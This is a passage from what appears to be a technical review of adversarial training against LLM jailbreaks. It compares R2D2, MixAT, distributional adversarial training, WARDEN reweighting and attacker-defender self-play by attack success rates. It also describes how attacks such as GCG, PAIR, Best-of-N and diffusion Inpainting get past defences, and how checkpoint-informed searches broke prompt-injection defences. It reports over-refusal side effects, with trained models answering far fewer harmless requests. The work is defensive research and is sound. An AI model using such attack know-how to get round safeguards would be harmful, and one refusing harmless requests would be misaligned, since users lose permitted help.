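R2D2 and paraphrase training each give almost complete protection against their own kind of attack but leave the model open to the other. With either method, at least one attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests. Most of the improvement comes from using both kinds of training, since DualAT reduces this to 22.5% without combining them in the same example. Combining them that way, as MixAT does, may help further, but the difference between DualAT and MixAT is only three requests out of 40.

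The R2D2 figures for PAIR and TAP are far below those of Mazeika and colleagues, while the figure for PAP is far above theirs. The gaps are too wide to be explained by a sample of 40 requests, so the two studies probably ran these attacks with different settings. In both studies, R2D2 stops GCG but leaves other attacks working, though the attacks that still work differ.

MixAT had similar success on larger models. After MixAT, at least one attack worked on 15.0% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 92.5% and 82.5% after CAT. But MixAT also made these models much less useful. The 14B model answered 40.4% of the harmless XSTest requests after MixAT, down from 99.2% before.

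Training on a wider range of attacks doesn't remove the need to refresh them. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (Their main results give 15.0%, not 12.5%, for the ordinary Zephyr run.) The paraphrases follow a fixed list of strategies, so the outdated attacks were probably the continuous perturbations.

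Paraphrases also take little compute. Training Zephyr took 4 hours on two A100s with MixAT and 6 hours 40 minutes with CAT. MixAT finished sooner only because it made fewer weight updates, 300 compared with CAT's 760. Each update took about 48 seconds with MixAT and about 32 with CAT.

Adding GCG attacks raised training time on one H200 from about 2 hours to 16, even though they made up only 10% of the training examples. Each attack ran for 100 steps. With a stored pool like R2D2's, the program could continue old suffixes for five steps instead of starting new ones for 100, which would cut the extra 14 hours to about 40 minutes. Paraphrases, which take less compute, would supply the rest of the variety. This estimate assumes that GCG steps account for all the extra time, and a model trained this way might be less robust, so the approach needs testing.

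### Sampling from a broader set of prompts

Forty persuasion strategies still leave out many ways to word a request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models can fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense, even though nobody optimised that wording against the model. They separate two sources of error. The training prompts may poorly represent what people could write, and the attack may miss the worst perturbation around each prompt. Most earlier work focused on the second.

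Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model produces an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can also produce prompts that would plausibly come before a given answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best on the model they wanted to defend, and ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

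Llama 3 8B was tested on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a different benchmark from the one used in training. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting uses a diffusion model to write prompts. "Any attack" also counts plain requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
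| Diffusion prompts, no continuous attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT with GCG and 93% after CAT.

DAT's lead depends entirely on Inpainting, which generates prompts by the same method that DAT uses for training. The other attacks succeeded on at most 18 of the 100 requests against DAT on Llama and at most 10 against MixAT. The comparison shows that DAT resists its own kind of attack on new requests, as R2D2 resists GCG, but not that it resists unfamiliar kinds. It also shows that MixAT is seriously vulnerable to Inpainting, though it had seemed almost fully robust under its own seven attacks.

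The third row of the table shows that varied prompts are not enough either. Without the continuous attack, the model resisted Inpainting but failed on 88% of requests under Best-of-N.

Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If the loss never exceeds M in size and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by an average distance d, then the average loss on the two differs by at most 2Md. It is hard to draw practical conclusions from this because nobody can measure d for all natural prompts, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution that the guarantee describes. M could also be very large, because they removed the cut-off that limited the loss in CAT.

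The experiments with different training prompts are more useful. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. When the 16 prompts were the least effective out of 1,000, the success rate was 61%. One effective prompt per behaviour did at least as well as sixteen ineffective ones. This is also a reason not to fill a pool with prompts that have stopped working.

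DAT chooses its text prompts once, using the undefended model, and recomputes only the continuous perturbations. Its prompts may go stale more slowly than GCG suffixes, because they depend less on the details of one model. When Hu and colleagues tried prompts made for Llama 3 8B on five other models, the diffusion prompts transferred much better than GCG's. Regenerating the prompts halfway through a training run would show whether staleness still matters.

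### Giving harder examples more weight

A developer can also change how much each attack counts. CAT averages the loss over a batch, so a few prompts that still break the model may have little influence among many that no longer do. WARDEN, the method introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives examples with a high loss more weight. If example i has loss L_i, its weight is:

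```
w_i = exp( L_i / τ ) / sum over j of exp( L_j / τ )
```

Suppose a batch has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Ordinary averaging gives the hard example 25% of the weight. With τ = 10 it gets 29%, and with τ = 1 it gets 71%. The most successful version recalculates τ for every batch and limits how far the weights should depart from equal.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Training minimises the highest average loss that an opponent could produce by reweighting the examples in the batch within that limit, rather than the ordinary average loss. The calculation uses losses that training already computes, so it needs no extra attack steps.

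The benefit was largest for CAPO, the version of continuous training that uses a preference loss. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless queries, down from 97.5%. On Zephyr 7B, attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless queries answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so part of the added robustness on Zephyr may reflect a greater tendency to refuse.

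The strength of the reweighting also matters. On Mistral 7B, one run that held the main part of τ fixed ended with an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. A limit that let the weights move too far also made the model less robust, probably because a few examples then dominated each batch.

WARDEN can't make training broader, because it only redistributes weight among the examples in the batch. A paraphrase that is missing from the data gets no weight at any τ. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* acknowledges that reweighting doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks. Its tests used plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, TAP or PAP. In a mixed pool, reweighting could even make training narrower if the hardest prompts all use one kind of attack. Tracking the total weight of each kind would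 reveal this.

### Training an attacker alongside the defender

An attacker model can write whole prompts, so its attacks can change form during training. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

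```
1  give the attacker a harmful or harmless seed request
2  the attacker rewrites it
3  the defender answers the rewritten request
4  a separate classifier judges the request and the answer
5  update the model's weights using the rewards for both roles
```

The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender earns the opposite reward. Including harmless seeds stops the defender from winning by refusing everything. Another reward encourages the attacker to keep rewrites of harmful seeds harmful and rewrites of harmless seeds harmless.

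R2D2 reuses individual prompts from earlier in training, while self-play reuses the attacker's weights and writes new prompts every time, so it has no pool of prompts to store or go stale. The attacker and defender share one set of weights, so self-play doesn't need extra memory for a second model.

Liu and colleagues use game theory to motivate the method. Suppose the attacker tries to minimise a reward that the defender tries to maximise, and a plain refusal always earns zero. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy. The expected reward must then be at least zero, because otherwise the defender would gain by refusing. No prompt can lead to a negative reward either, because the attacker would gain by switching to it. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the classifier that assigns the rewards, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. The attacker also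 receives additional rewards in practice, so the game is not exactly the one in the proof.

Whether an attacker's prompts become less varied depends on whether the defender is also learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its prompts were varied at first but converged on a few patterns, such as requests about disinformation campaigns, even when the seeds were about other things. With self-play, where the defender learns too, the prompts stayed more varied, and the final diversity score was 17.8% higher. A plausible reason is that the same trick keeps working against a fixed defender but stops working once the defender learns to resist it.

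The diversity score compares the meanings of prompts. Two prompts on different subjects count as diverse even if both use the same trick, so a high score doesn't show that the attacker discovered new kinds of attack. Results on attacks from outside the self-play game are better evidence. Across 14 benchmarks, self-play lowered attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had safety training.

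Self-play could also make the defender forget how to resist an attack once the attacker stops using it, because the defender no longer trains against it. A small store of earlier attacks would let a developer check for this and replay any that start working again. Liu and colleagues mention two other systems from about the same time, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that also train attackers and defenders together.

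### What a low success rate can hide

Even when testing includes more kinds of attack, each search may stop too soon. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) followed defences through their training checkpoints and found attacks that a fresh search had missed. This raised measured attack success rates from near zero to as high as 96%.

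These defences were designed to stop models from following instructions hidden in documents, so the figure doesn't apply directly to R2D2 or MixAT. But it suggests that when GCG fails against them from a fresh start, the cause may be a poor starting point rather than a robust model. The 5.5% success rate against R2D2 is therefore a lower limit on what a stronger GCG search could achieve. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should use their training records, which outsiders lack, to test a defence before releasing it.
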